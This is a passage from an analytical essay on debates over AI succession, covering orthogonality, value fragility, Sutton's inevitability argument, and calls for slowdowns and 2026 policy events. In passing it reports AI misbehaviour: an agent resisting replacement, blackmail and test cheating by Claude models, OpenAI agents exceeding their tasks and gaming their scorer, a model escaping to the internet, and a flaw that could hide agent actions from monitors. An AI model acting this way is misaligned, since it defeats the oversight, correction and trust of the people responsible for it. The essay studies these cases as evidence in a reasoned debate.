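Some philosophers think that once we have explained everything a brain does, no further fact about experience remains. On their view, asking whether an AI is conscious amounts to asking which internal processes we should care about, which is a question of values. Soares wonders what fraction of alien minds we would "count" as having somebody home once the science was complete. A disagreement about whether AI successors would be conscious may therefore be about facts, or about values even though it sounds factual, depending on which theory of consciousness is true.

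### Whether intelligence brings worthwhile goals

Even conscious successors might do nothing worthwhile with the universe. Many people expect that a mind far more intelligent than ours would not waste the galaxies on something stupid. The usual reply is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The stock example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it, much as a person can know the rules of a religion without following them.

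People use the orthogonality thesis to make claims of different strengths. The most modest is that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. Yudkowsky also defends the claim that someone who fully understood intelligence could build one without any special difficulty. People sometimes go further and predict that the AIs we build will have goals almost unrelated to their intelligence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the possibility but then rely on the prediction, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

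Writers on the forum LessWrong debated the prediction in 2026. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible but doubts that they would win. lumpenspace argues that a goal depends on some picture of the world, and that a system that keeps learning will keep changing its picture. To go on maximising paperclips, it would have to preserve the human idea of a bent piece of wire each time its understanding of physics changed radically. It would also have to keep treating paperclips as its ultimate aim after discovering that the aim was an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to spend effort on any of this, and lumpenspace expects such rivals to prevail in a long competition.

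The main supporting example is humans. Evolution gave us drives for food, sex and status, yet we built the Large Hadron Collider. lumpenspace grants that we still like sugar, but thinks our goals became broader and more abstract as our intelligence grew.

One critic replied that even a paperclip maximiser would do science and gather resources, so it might behave just like its rival until the competition was over. Another pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics, although it overturns their picture of the world. lumpenspace answered that a physics course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. That is true, but it suggests that the gain in intelligence itself would have to change the goals, since a new picture of the world evidently doesn't.

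A further objection is that thinking uses energy, so competition also eliminates minds that think more than they need to. The winners might be probes just clever enough to copy themselves and consume everything within reach. Defenders of the post replied that intelligence gains more resources than it uses, since the most intelligent species on Earth controls the most resources. However, humans have so far always had new resources to unlock, which wouldn't be true of a civilisation that had already found all the useful technology.

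lumpenspace considers the possibility of a permanent winner the real crux. An AI with a stupid goal might only need to win once, after which it could prevent any rivals from arising. The post's answer is that staying in power forever would itself take enormous intelligence. But an AI that used enormous intelligence to protect a fixed goal is exactly what the orthogonality thesis allows, so this answer seems weak.

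So far the disagreement is factual, and lumpenspace lists results that would count against the argument. One is that models keep their literal training targets as they become more capable and their picture of the world changes. Another is that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments. Researchers could test both on a small scale, but they couldn't test whether one agent's win would be permanent.

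Calling a goal "stupid" can mean that it is a handicap in competition or that it isn't worth pursuing. The selection argument concerns only the first meaning, but it should reassure people only if the winners' goals are worthwhile. Successors that spent a billion years building larger computers in order to design still larger ones would have outgrown paperclips, as lumpenspace predicts. Whether their world would be better than one full of paperclips is a question of values, and if nobody in it were conscious, Faggella would presumably say that it wouldn't be. The post ends with the thought that a superintelligence wouldn't use the stars to make paperclips when it could use them to gain "higher capacity for spending stars", which leaves open what the capacity is for.

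Some people in the discussion did disagree about this. lumpenspace held that a universe organised around growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can create new value. One critic replied that more human intelligence is good because it belongs to human souls, and he expected an explosion of machine intelligence to produce something he strongly didn't want. Another participant found that "intelligence is good" matched her feelings better than "human intelligence is good". She and the critic could accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

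### What would come about by default

The objection lumpenspace takes most seriously comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky argues that human values have many separate parts and that losing just one can ruin the whole. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. One that lacked only our concern for experience might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody enjoyed. He adds that nothing in nature or in pure reason would supply the missing part. He concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its values are inherited from ours in detail.

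lumpenspace replies that human values may be fragile without value as such being fragile. If value means richer thought, understanding and beauty, then human brains may not be the only things that can steer toward it. This is partly a definitional disagreement, because the two writers measure worth differently. But Yudkowsky isn't measuring it by present human tastes.

In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a broader standard, which includes whatever we would come to value if we knew more, thought longer and understood other beings better. He thinks an alien galaxy might seem bizarre at first but turn out to be worth as much as our own once we understood it. He says he and other alignment theorists would be fine with a "weird and wonderful" civilisation of non-organic beings. They object to paperclip maximisers because they predict that supporters of such machines would be as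 horrified as they are if they saw and really understood what the machines had made. In his view, the two sides differ in their "empirical predictions" but agree about how widely to extend concern.

The standard still refers to what humans would approve of after reflection, but it doesn't quite settle the argument by definition, because a great many kinds of AI civilisation could in principle meet it. Yudkowsky makes the factual claim that AIs with random goals would achieve only a tiny fraction of what the standard allows. A supporter of AI succession can dispute that claim, or can reject the standard on the grounds that human approval, however well informed, shouldn't decide what is good.

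Soares extends the argument in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He would consider it a win if strange artificial minds filled the future with their own kinds of fun. But he thinks delight in other kinds of minds is a human trait, and that an AI wouldn't have it unless something put it there. In his essay on superintelligence, he traces the trait to our ancestors, who depended on people outside their families, were not clever enough to calculate the exact benefit of each favour, and became powerful too quickly for evolution to narrow their sympathies again. AI training doesn't repeat this history. He illustrates the trait with imaginary ant-people who would gladly murder us and lay eggs in our corpses, and who trade with us only because we are well defended. He predicts that humans would still find them charming and draw cartoons about them.

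Christiano, who gave one of the forecasts that Newman compares, goes further toward the supporters. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he separates two questions that people tend to merge: whether an AI's interests matter morally, and whether it would be a good successor, one to which we could reasonably hand control of the universe. An AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run everything. He also warns that people will easily come to sympathise with AIs, whether or not the AIs deserve it. But he thinks that some unaligned AIs could be good successors. These might include minds that arose through something like evolution, because we would want another civilisation in our position to give minds like ours a chance. This argument depends on how similar the AIs' situation and motives would be to ours, and views about that are again mostly outcome beliefs.

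Christiano and Soares disagree about whether AIs would leave us alive. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argues that humans care at least slightly about weaker creatures getting what they want. An AI that cared even that slightly could let humanity live on a trillionth of the universe's resources. Humans are the only example we have, and their kindness may have depended on many accidents. According to one paraphrase of his argument, this possibility might lower the chance of AI kindness from 50% to 10%, but not to 0.1%. Christiano says Yudkowsky's reasoning would imply perhaps a 5% chance that evolved aliens would be nice and roughly no chance that machine-learning systems would be.

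Soares doubted that humans are kind in the required sense. If he could help fish for five dollars, he would rather help them become creatures who understood friendship than give them what they want now. Another participant expected that, after long reflection, he would give no special weight to beings just because they already existed, and would favour better ones that could exist instead. Christiano thought most people would consult the fish, and that ordinary readers would be sceptical of such strong claims about human nature. He seems right that few people regard being replaced by something better as help. It is much less clear how much we can learn about machines from human habits. One reader asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of cruelty, and Christiano conceded that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want.

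Even if Christiano is right, a trace of kindness would protect only the people already here, and the AIs could still do anything with the rest of the universe. Christiano gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and thinks a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. All three writers could welcome a future of non-human minds, but they oppose the successors they expect people to build.

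### Human descendants as the comparison

Hanson argues that our own descendants will be strange to us, so humans won't keep their present values even in a world without AI successors, though opponents often assume they will when they compare the two worlds. Our ancestors would have disliked many of the values we hold now, and our descendants' values will probably change at least as much, whether or not anyone builds AI.

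In the same comments, Christiano says Hanson and Sutton grant that, from a human perspective, it would be better if humans got what they wanted. But he says they don't think we should make enormous sacrifices for this, or keep AIs as slaves forever, since we wouldn't accept that treatment if our situations were reversed. In his account, they also consider the paperclip maximiser unrealistic because it assumes the AI's world would be sterile. Christiano thinks that Soares either doesn't understand this position or avoids its important parts.

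The summary combines value claims with a prediction. Someone could care about fairness to AIs and be grateful for past changes in values whatever the successors would be like. The prediction is that the successors' world wouldn't be sterile, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject. If it is wrong, the appeal to fairness is much weaker, because there may be nobody to be fair to.

The strongest reply to Hanson is that how values change matters as well as how far. Our descendants would start from our values and revise them through experience and argument, and they would still have brains that feel pain, affection and boredom. We might well approve of where they ended up if we had followed each step. AIs could have a far wider range of values, and nothing guarantees they would arrive at them by a path we would approve of. One reader of Hanson's blog said he would be sad if the future shared all his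 present values, because it would mean we had failed to learn, but he still thought most possible values would lead to a wasted civilisation. Another asked whether a world of automated factories building self-driving cars, with no people in it, would have different values from ours or none at all.

Hanson can answer that AIs descend from us too, since they learn from human culture. Language models do learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so supporters have more reason to expect them to resemble us than they would an AI that only learned to win games. But a system can learn to describe our values without sharing them, and it isn't clear which of these training mostly achieves. The objection to Hanson is also weakened by the fact that human change isn't always guided by reflection. If competition or accident drives it, our descendants might also end up with values we would never have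 approved of.

### Soares's grades

In his essay on superintelligence, Soares grades possible futures on a seven-step scale. The "reachable universe" is the part we could settle before reaching the limits set by physics or the borders of another advanced civilisation. The right-hand column shows his odds, converted to percentages, for one scenario, in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens or alien AIs overpower them.

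| Grade | Meaning | Humans without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with wonderful human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
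| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

Soares gives ordinary humans an 82% chance of achieving at least a Weak Utopia if they keep control of the reachable universe. But he thinks there is only a 20% chance that they would keep control. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower them and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would. Their overall chance of keeping control and achieving at least a Weak Utopia is therefore about 16%, which is why he thinks giving up superintelligence permanently would be a catastrophically bad idea.

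If humans build a superintelligence and align it, he thinks a Strong Utopia is practically certain. If they fail to align it, he sees about a 90% chance of a universe that mostly lacks conscious experience. He guesses that a random alien species would do much better than an empty universe but far worse than humans without superintelligence.

The scale mixes facts with values and definitions. One reader complained that it built the answers into the question, because aligned AI was good by definition and misaligned AI bad. This is partly right, since Soares defines alignment as aiming an AI at what we would ideally want. But a misaligned AI could in principle still make a Pretty Good world, so his claim that it almost certainly wouldn't is a prediction. Another reader asked what "value" meant and was told to use his own conception of it. So someone who values great works of science even when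 nobody experiences them might rate a universe of unconscious researchers well above an empty one, while expecting the same future as Soares.

Another reader agreed that a misaligned AI would turn out badly but put only 60% on Unconscious Meh, with 10% on Conscious Meh and 30% on Weak Dystopia. He reasoned that developers train AIs on targets that mean something to humans, such as predicting what people will do, without capturing what people value. An AI trained this way might fill the universe with distorted versions of human life. Resemblance to humans makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, which is a problem for supporters who take comfort in AIs learning from us. Soares makes a similar point about aliens. He considers them the most likely source of both the best and the worst non-human futures, because conscious minds are more likely to have goals that involve consciousness.

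### An argument on a supporter's own terms

*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* (2025), a LessWrong post, borrows two characters from the commenter Cleo Nardo. Mundane Mandy wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, so she opposes succession. Galaxy-brain Gavin wants intelligence to flourish over the long term and doesn't care what form it takes. The post argues that Gavin's own values should lead him to oppose succession too.

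The argument relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably keep going. Life has improved itself from the primordial soup to modern civilisation. An AI that replaced humans would have improved itself for a far shorter time, and mostly with human help. It would therefore be more likely to stagnate or die out, and its failure would end all progress.

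In the simplest version of the rule, something that has lasted $T$ years has a probability of $T/(T+t)$ of lasting another $t$ years. The chance of lasting another million years is over 99.9% if we count from the origin of life, about four billion years ago, but only 23% if we count from the origin of our species, about 300,000 years ago. The answer depends on what we regard as the thing that has lasted. Hanson, who sees AIs as our descendants, could count them as part of the same four-billion-year line, and then the rule wouldn't favour humans. The post measures accumulated self-improvement instead of years, but its answer also depends on whose record the AI inherits.

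The post uses a thought experiment to try to answer the objection that a superintelligence could work out whatever it lacked. Suppose someone replaces all ants with "Ants 2.0", which are as intelligent as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests, lay scent trails or care for their young. They would soon die out, leaving no ants at all, so a gain in intelligence doesn't always make up for lost instincts. However, a superintelligence could study biology and history in a way that a pigeon can't study ant colonies. An AI able to take over the world would also need to know a lot about keeping itself running. The post's best answer is that destroying humanity may be much easier than flourishing afterwards, as nuclear weapons suggest.

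The post tentatively suggests that the missing trait might be the right degree of stability. An AI that was too cautious about modifying itself could get stuck forever, and one that was too eager could gradually fall apart. Human generations strike a balance because children resemble their parents but are not copies of them.

In the comments, a reader asked why Gavin couldn't let AIs take control and keep humans alive to help the AIs out of any rut. The reply was that the AIs' own values might cause the rut, and humans would then need enough control to change something the AIs wanted to keep. It cited experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent resisted replacement even by a model with the same goals. Those experiments put the agent in artificial situations, so they show that such resistance is possible, but not how common it would be in a mature civilisation of AIs.

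The reader's objection still limits what the argument can establish. If Gavin values humans as a safeguard, he has a strong reason to oppose their extinction but a weaker one to oppose AI rule with humans still around. He also has no reason to oppose succession forever. If AIs governed themselves for a long time without stagnating, perhaps in a region where failure wouldn't matter much, the post's reasoning would count in their favour, though Mandy would still object.

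## Whether anyone can steer which future comes about

Galaxy-brain Gavin's reasons for opposing succession matter only if someone can prevent it, or can at least affect which AIs take over. Beliefs about whether anyone can do so are steering beliefs, and they can divide people who agree about everything else.

Suppose Eva and Finn rank all possible worlds alike and agree about what each would contain. Both want successors with rich lives, and both think that if companies keep building AI at the present pace, there is a 50% chance of such successors and a 50% chance of successors with nothing of value. Eva thinks a ten-year delay would raise the chance of the better kind to 70%, because researchers would have time to learn how to make them. Finn thinks it would lower the chance to 30%, because only careful developers would respect the delay. So Eva will campaign for the delay and Finn against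 it. Both support succession, but a passer-by might conclude that only Finn does.

Now suppose Gita thinks the chance is 50% whatever anyone does. In the expected-utility formula, $P(s \mid a)$ is then the same for every action, so every action gets the same score regardless of her values. She can look forward to the future or dread it, but she has no reason to campaign. Few people go this far, though anyone who calls succession inevitable comes close.

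### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton set out his argument for inevitability in 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four premises:

- No government or organisation dominates the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
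- Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, but he allows that the successors might be augmented humans instead of AIs. Some opponents of AI succession would accept a world run by augmented humans, so his conclusion is broader than the one they dispute. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises and his conclusion.

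Although nobody runs the world at present, people can ban one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1963, and they still agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

The lack of a dominant power might not last, either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a camp of experts who expect the first actor with a superintelligence to be able to disarm everyone else and shut down all other AI projects. If they are right, progress in AI would create the dominant power whose absence Sutton relies on, and that power could decide to develop AI no further.

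The premise about understanding intelligence is hard to dispute if researchers have unlimited time. Sutton has put the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. But understanding intelligence would also make the future easier to steer. Sutton contrasts children, whom we produce without knowing how their minds work, with designed minds, which we would understand and could therefore change. If he is right, the designers should have considerable influence over what their successors are like. They would have much less if companies reached superintelligence without understanding it, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

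Whether researchers will stop at human level depends on what people choose to do, so it isn't a purely technical forecast. Some of those who would have to stop have begun asking for limits. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence may become. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree not to cross certain thresholds until they can monitor AI behaviour better, but he didn't say where to set the first one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A company would probably respect such limits only if its rivals did too,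 so this premise depends heavily on the premise that nobody is in charge.

The claim that intelligence brings power describes humans' relation to other animals better than relations among humans, where very clever people often work for someone else. A superintelligence might gain enormous resources and still hold them on behalf of people. Opponents of succession who work on alignment hope for this outcome, but Sutton's argument requires the arrangement to break down eventually.

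Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of all four, which is far less certainty than "inevitable" implies.

Sutton's conclusion becomes more likely over longer periods, however, because a ban on superintelligence would have to hold forever to prevent succession, which has to happen only once. If a ban has a 95% chance of surviving each decade, it has roughly even odds of lasting 135 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. This is probably the best reason to take his conclusion seriously. But these odds depend on the risk of failure never falling, and 135 years is a long delay. Several generations would live under human rule, and what they learned could change which AIs eventually took over.

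### Inevitable but still open

Even if some kind of succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we know which kind. Sutton accepts this when he grants that the possibilities include good and bad outcomes. It also doesn't follow that succession is good. Ageing has so far been inevitable too, and few people think that makes it good.

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession, including what he calls the point of view of the universe. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, and that people who consider the present world bad will be more open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. He also didn't think regarding AIs as part of humanity would help much. If we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power even though they were human.

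Sutton doubts that people have much control over the future. He points out that most people have no influence on who controls nuclear weapons. He would prefer people to pursue their own local goals, because those who try to impose their plans on the whole future will come into conflict.

How far he is right depends on whose control he means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It treats control as a matter of degree that varies with who has it and at what level. On this definition, an ordinary citizen may have almost no control over AI while the head of an AI company has quite a lot, since the company decides how to train a model and when to release it. A person can influence which minds exist at the start of the next billion years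 without controlling the whole period.

By the end of the interview, Sutton had accepted some steering. Patel compared developing AI to raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then allowed that people might teach AIs general principles, and added that change should be voluntary. It isn't clear what "voluntary" would mean if people couldn't refuse succession. They might still be able to choose when it happened and what form it took, but then the future would be much more open than "inevitable" suggests.

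### Competition or choice

Even if developers chose their AIs' values well, competition might undo the choice. This generalizes lumpenspace's argument that selection would eliminate stupid goals, because the same process could eliminate good ones.

Competition has always shaped values. Animals that cared about neither food nor offspring left few descendants. Many people who study AI risk expect competition to stop shaping values, because a sufficiently advanced AI could design successors that share its goals exactly. Whatever values were dominant at that point would stay dominant. Others expect competition to go on shaping values for as long as there are minds.

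Suppose one AI loves hard work and another loves leisure. If the lover of leisure were clever enough, it would foresee that it would lose by relaxing too early. It would work just as hard, gather just as many resources, and enjoy them after the competition was over. Any values would then do equally well in the competition.

But this assumes an AI can pass on its values without putting itself at a disadvantage. Whenever the leisure-loving AI designed a more capable successor, it would have to check that the successor still loved leisure. A rival that cared only that its successors were powerful could skip this check and try bolder designs.

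Small differences in growth rate compound over time. If a careless line of AIs and a careful one started with equal resources, and the careless line doubled its resources every year while the careful line grew by 90% a year, the careless line would have about 13 times as much after fifty years.

Sutton gives a reason to think the checks would take a lot of work. He imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to study different subjects and then takes back what they have learned. The new knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that could change or even destroy the original mind. An AI that wanted to keep its values would have to inspect everything it learned from its copies.

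Other considerations favour stable values. AIs could perhaps read one another's code, which would make it far easier for them to check one another's values than it is for humans, who can't look inside their children's minds. One AI or government might also win outright and ban competitors, although its own parts might go on competing and it would struggle to enforce the ban across interstellar distances. There is also less to gain from expanding recklessly once all resources have an owner.

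If competition continues, an AI probably can't serve human values forever and still keep up with equally powerful rivals, which is a problem for opponents who rely on alignment. But a fanatical paperclip maximiser would have the same disadvantage, so a future without alignment might not be as empty as Yudkowsky expects. The best way to steer might then be to create successors that we would be glad to see flourish while pursuing their own goals, such as accurate emulations of human brains. Starting with good successors could have lasting effects, since humans still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

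If values become fixed early, the people who build the first powerful AIs will have far more influence, and nobody will be able to correct their mistakes.

### Whether developers can set an AI's values

Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers can't choose an AI's values, at least with anything like present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe several points at which the attempt can fail. Training may reward something other than what the developers had in mind. The AI may then develop preferences that only roughly match those rewards, and once it has more power, it may satisfy those preferences in ways nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, since an observer of our distant ancestors would have struggled to predict that humans would love ice cream.

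Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that training an AI is not much like evolution. (All three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they write that critics accuse them of endangering the world with their work.) Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure behind today's AI models, directly adjusts all the connections in a network. Barnett and colleagues think it has more in common with how a brain learns, and they consider the results of human upbringing fairly predictable. For example, people who grow up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

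They seem right about evolution, but upbringing may not be a much better guide. Children are born with social instincts that make them care what others think. Nobody knows whether a network acquires anything similar when it learns to produce the behaviour its trainers reward.

The book's online appendix lists real cases of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model, and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that the behaviour is distinctly human and rare.

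It hardly matters for steering whether an unwanted drive is human or alien, because the developers didn't want it either way. A commenter on the essay similarly said that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, probably because of selfish preferences. The difference matters more for beliefs about outcomes, because a supporter of succession could reasonably expect more from successors with familiar human faults than from successors with drives nobody recognises. The cases in the appendix therefore support Yudkowsky and Soares on whether developers can control AI, but they give less support to the claim that the world AI would create would be worthless.

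The two sides also disagree about how to interpret good behavior by AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly talk weak evidence, because developers keep training a model until it talks that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, we could suspect that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

Their analogy favors their own case a little too much, since we have long experience of colleagues and none of superintelligences. But they can fairly ask what observation would count against the book's theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares could ask the same about theirs. Both theories are compatible with AIs being mostly agreeable while they are too weak to take over, but differ about what happens once AIs are strong enough.

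A more promising crux is whether people will have time to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say alignment has to work on the first try, because engineers can test their methods only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AIs have about as much power as Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They say people could learn from these AIs what was going wrong. They also point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems. A long intermediate period would help, but how much would depend on whether AIs kept behaving the same way once they no longer needed to cooperate.

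Amadori and colleagues show how much depends on this question. They sort expert opinion into three doctrines:

| Doctrine | Expected pace and impact | Expected control |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence may come within a few years and give the first actor overwhelming power | Its operators can keep it under control |
| Extinction | Largely the same pace and extent of progress | Humans will lose control, leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment |
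| Replacement | AI takes over many human tasks but doesn't end or fundamentally reshape civilisation | No catastrophe such as human extinction |

The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. But someone who thinks the winner can control a superintelligence has a strong reason to race, and someone who thinks nobody can control it has a strong reason to stop everyone from racing. These two people can favor directly opposed policies even if they have the same values.

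The scheme classifies predictions, so it has no separate category for people who support succession. Sutton, like the extinction camp, expects that humans won't stay in charge, but he tells people to think positively about it. His dispute with that camp must be about what the successors would be like, or about how much it matters that humans stay in charge.

### What delay would buy

People who want to slow AI down usually argue that safety research needs time to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time for better monitoring and security, alignment, testing and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). None of these priorities is directly about whether an AI is conscious, so a supporter like Faggella, who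 wants successors with experiences, might favour a delay and still think Amodei would spend it on the wrong questions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers and governments can steer the outcome because the risk depends heavily on their choices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He also worries that Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to set an example of responsible practice encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too.

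Finn's objection was that a less careful developer might take the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Even if the lead over China is a full year, a six-week delay uses up more than a tenth of it.

Amodei also wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop the next one. If each wait delayed American companies by its full length and China did nothing similar, the American lead would disappear after two to six generations of models. The actual delay would be shorter because companies could continue development with their older models in the meantime. Still, the calculation shows why he also wants coordination with China and controls on chip exports.

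Sutton fears that a delay would bring central control. In a 2025 talk reported by BetaKit, he put limits on computing power, letters calling for a pause, and efforts to align AI with people's goals in the same category as calls to control human speech. He thinks fear drives all of them. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admits that humans are often bad at it.

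Others have made narrower versions of the complaint. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that Amodei gives the regulator a kill switch and has no plan for keeping the regulator honest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, argues that large companies can afford the proposed rules but start-ups can't.

A permanent ban might also lead to stagnation. An authority strong enough to stop everyone from building AI could suppress other kinds of experiment too, and nobody could replace it if it decayed. Supporters have the most obvious reason to worry about this, but anyone who hopes for a great human future has reason to worry too.

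The best reply to Sutton uses his own premises. Cooperation protects people when they have something to offer and can refuse a deal without serious loss. But if the most intelligent beings gain most of the power, humans will eventually have little to offer, and the machines may no longer benefit from cooperating with them. Decentralised cooperation might work well among AIs of roughly equal strength yet give humans no protection.

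A slowdown could also come about without a central authority, if rival companies agreed on common limits because each feared what the others might build. That would be just the kind of cooperation Sutton recommends. It's harder to know what to do about a company that won't join. Amodei would make the limits law, but then Sutton's objection to central control applies again.

Supporters and opponents can both want a delay, for example to keep options open, and both can reject one if they think it would give the wrong people control over the future.

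### The events of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. Sutton could cite this as confirmation that nobody is in charge. But the signatories evidently believe that people can build the missing tools, since they asked the government to support the effort.

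In the same month, AI agents at OpenAI caused a serious incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was scoring them, according to NDTV Profit's summary of Amodei's account. The incident did little tangible damage. Yudkowsky and Soares could say the developers didn't get the behaviour they wanted. Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure of its success, as one of the most plausible risks. They could describe the incident as the kind of limited failure people can learn from.

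What OpenAI did next partly supports each side. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. This looks like the process of correction that Barnett and colleagues describe. But two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

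Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, postponing the training of its next model from November to January. It also barred the use of any new frontier-advancing model in research on more capable successors for 14 days. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

No law required either company to stop, so some restraint is evidently possible despite competition. But OpenAI's pause lasted less than a month and, by the company's own account, hurt its competitive position. Google meanwhile released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A pause of a few weeks shows that researchers can stop temporarily, which is consistent with Sutton's premise that they won't stop for good.

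The White House accord is a better test of voluntary cooperation. Six US companies signed it on 29 September, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they keep these promises even when doing so is against their interests, that would support Sutton's faith in decentralised cooperation but weaken his claim that nobody can coordinate. If a company breaks its promises and faces no consequences, the case for a law will be stronger. None of the commitments CNA lists would limit how capable an AI the companies may build.

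As of early December, the United States had passed no new law to slow AI down. The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections could lead to one, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on what Washington calls "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents through a direct channel and to exchange methods for testing advanced models. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent added that this wouldn't affect the countries' competition for AI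 supremacy. The US had tightened its restrictions on chips for China only days before.

At the same summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The talks are weak evidence that rival powers can reach some agreements. But a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is a much smaller concession than giving up a superintelligence, which neither government has offered to do.

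## The value differences that remain when the facts are fixed

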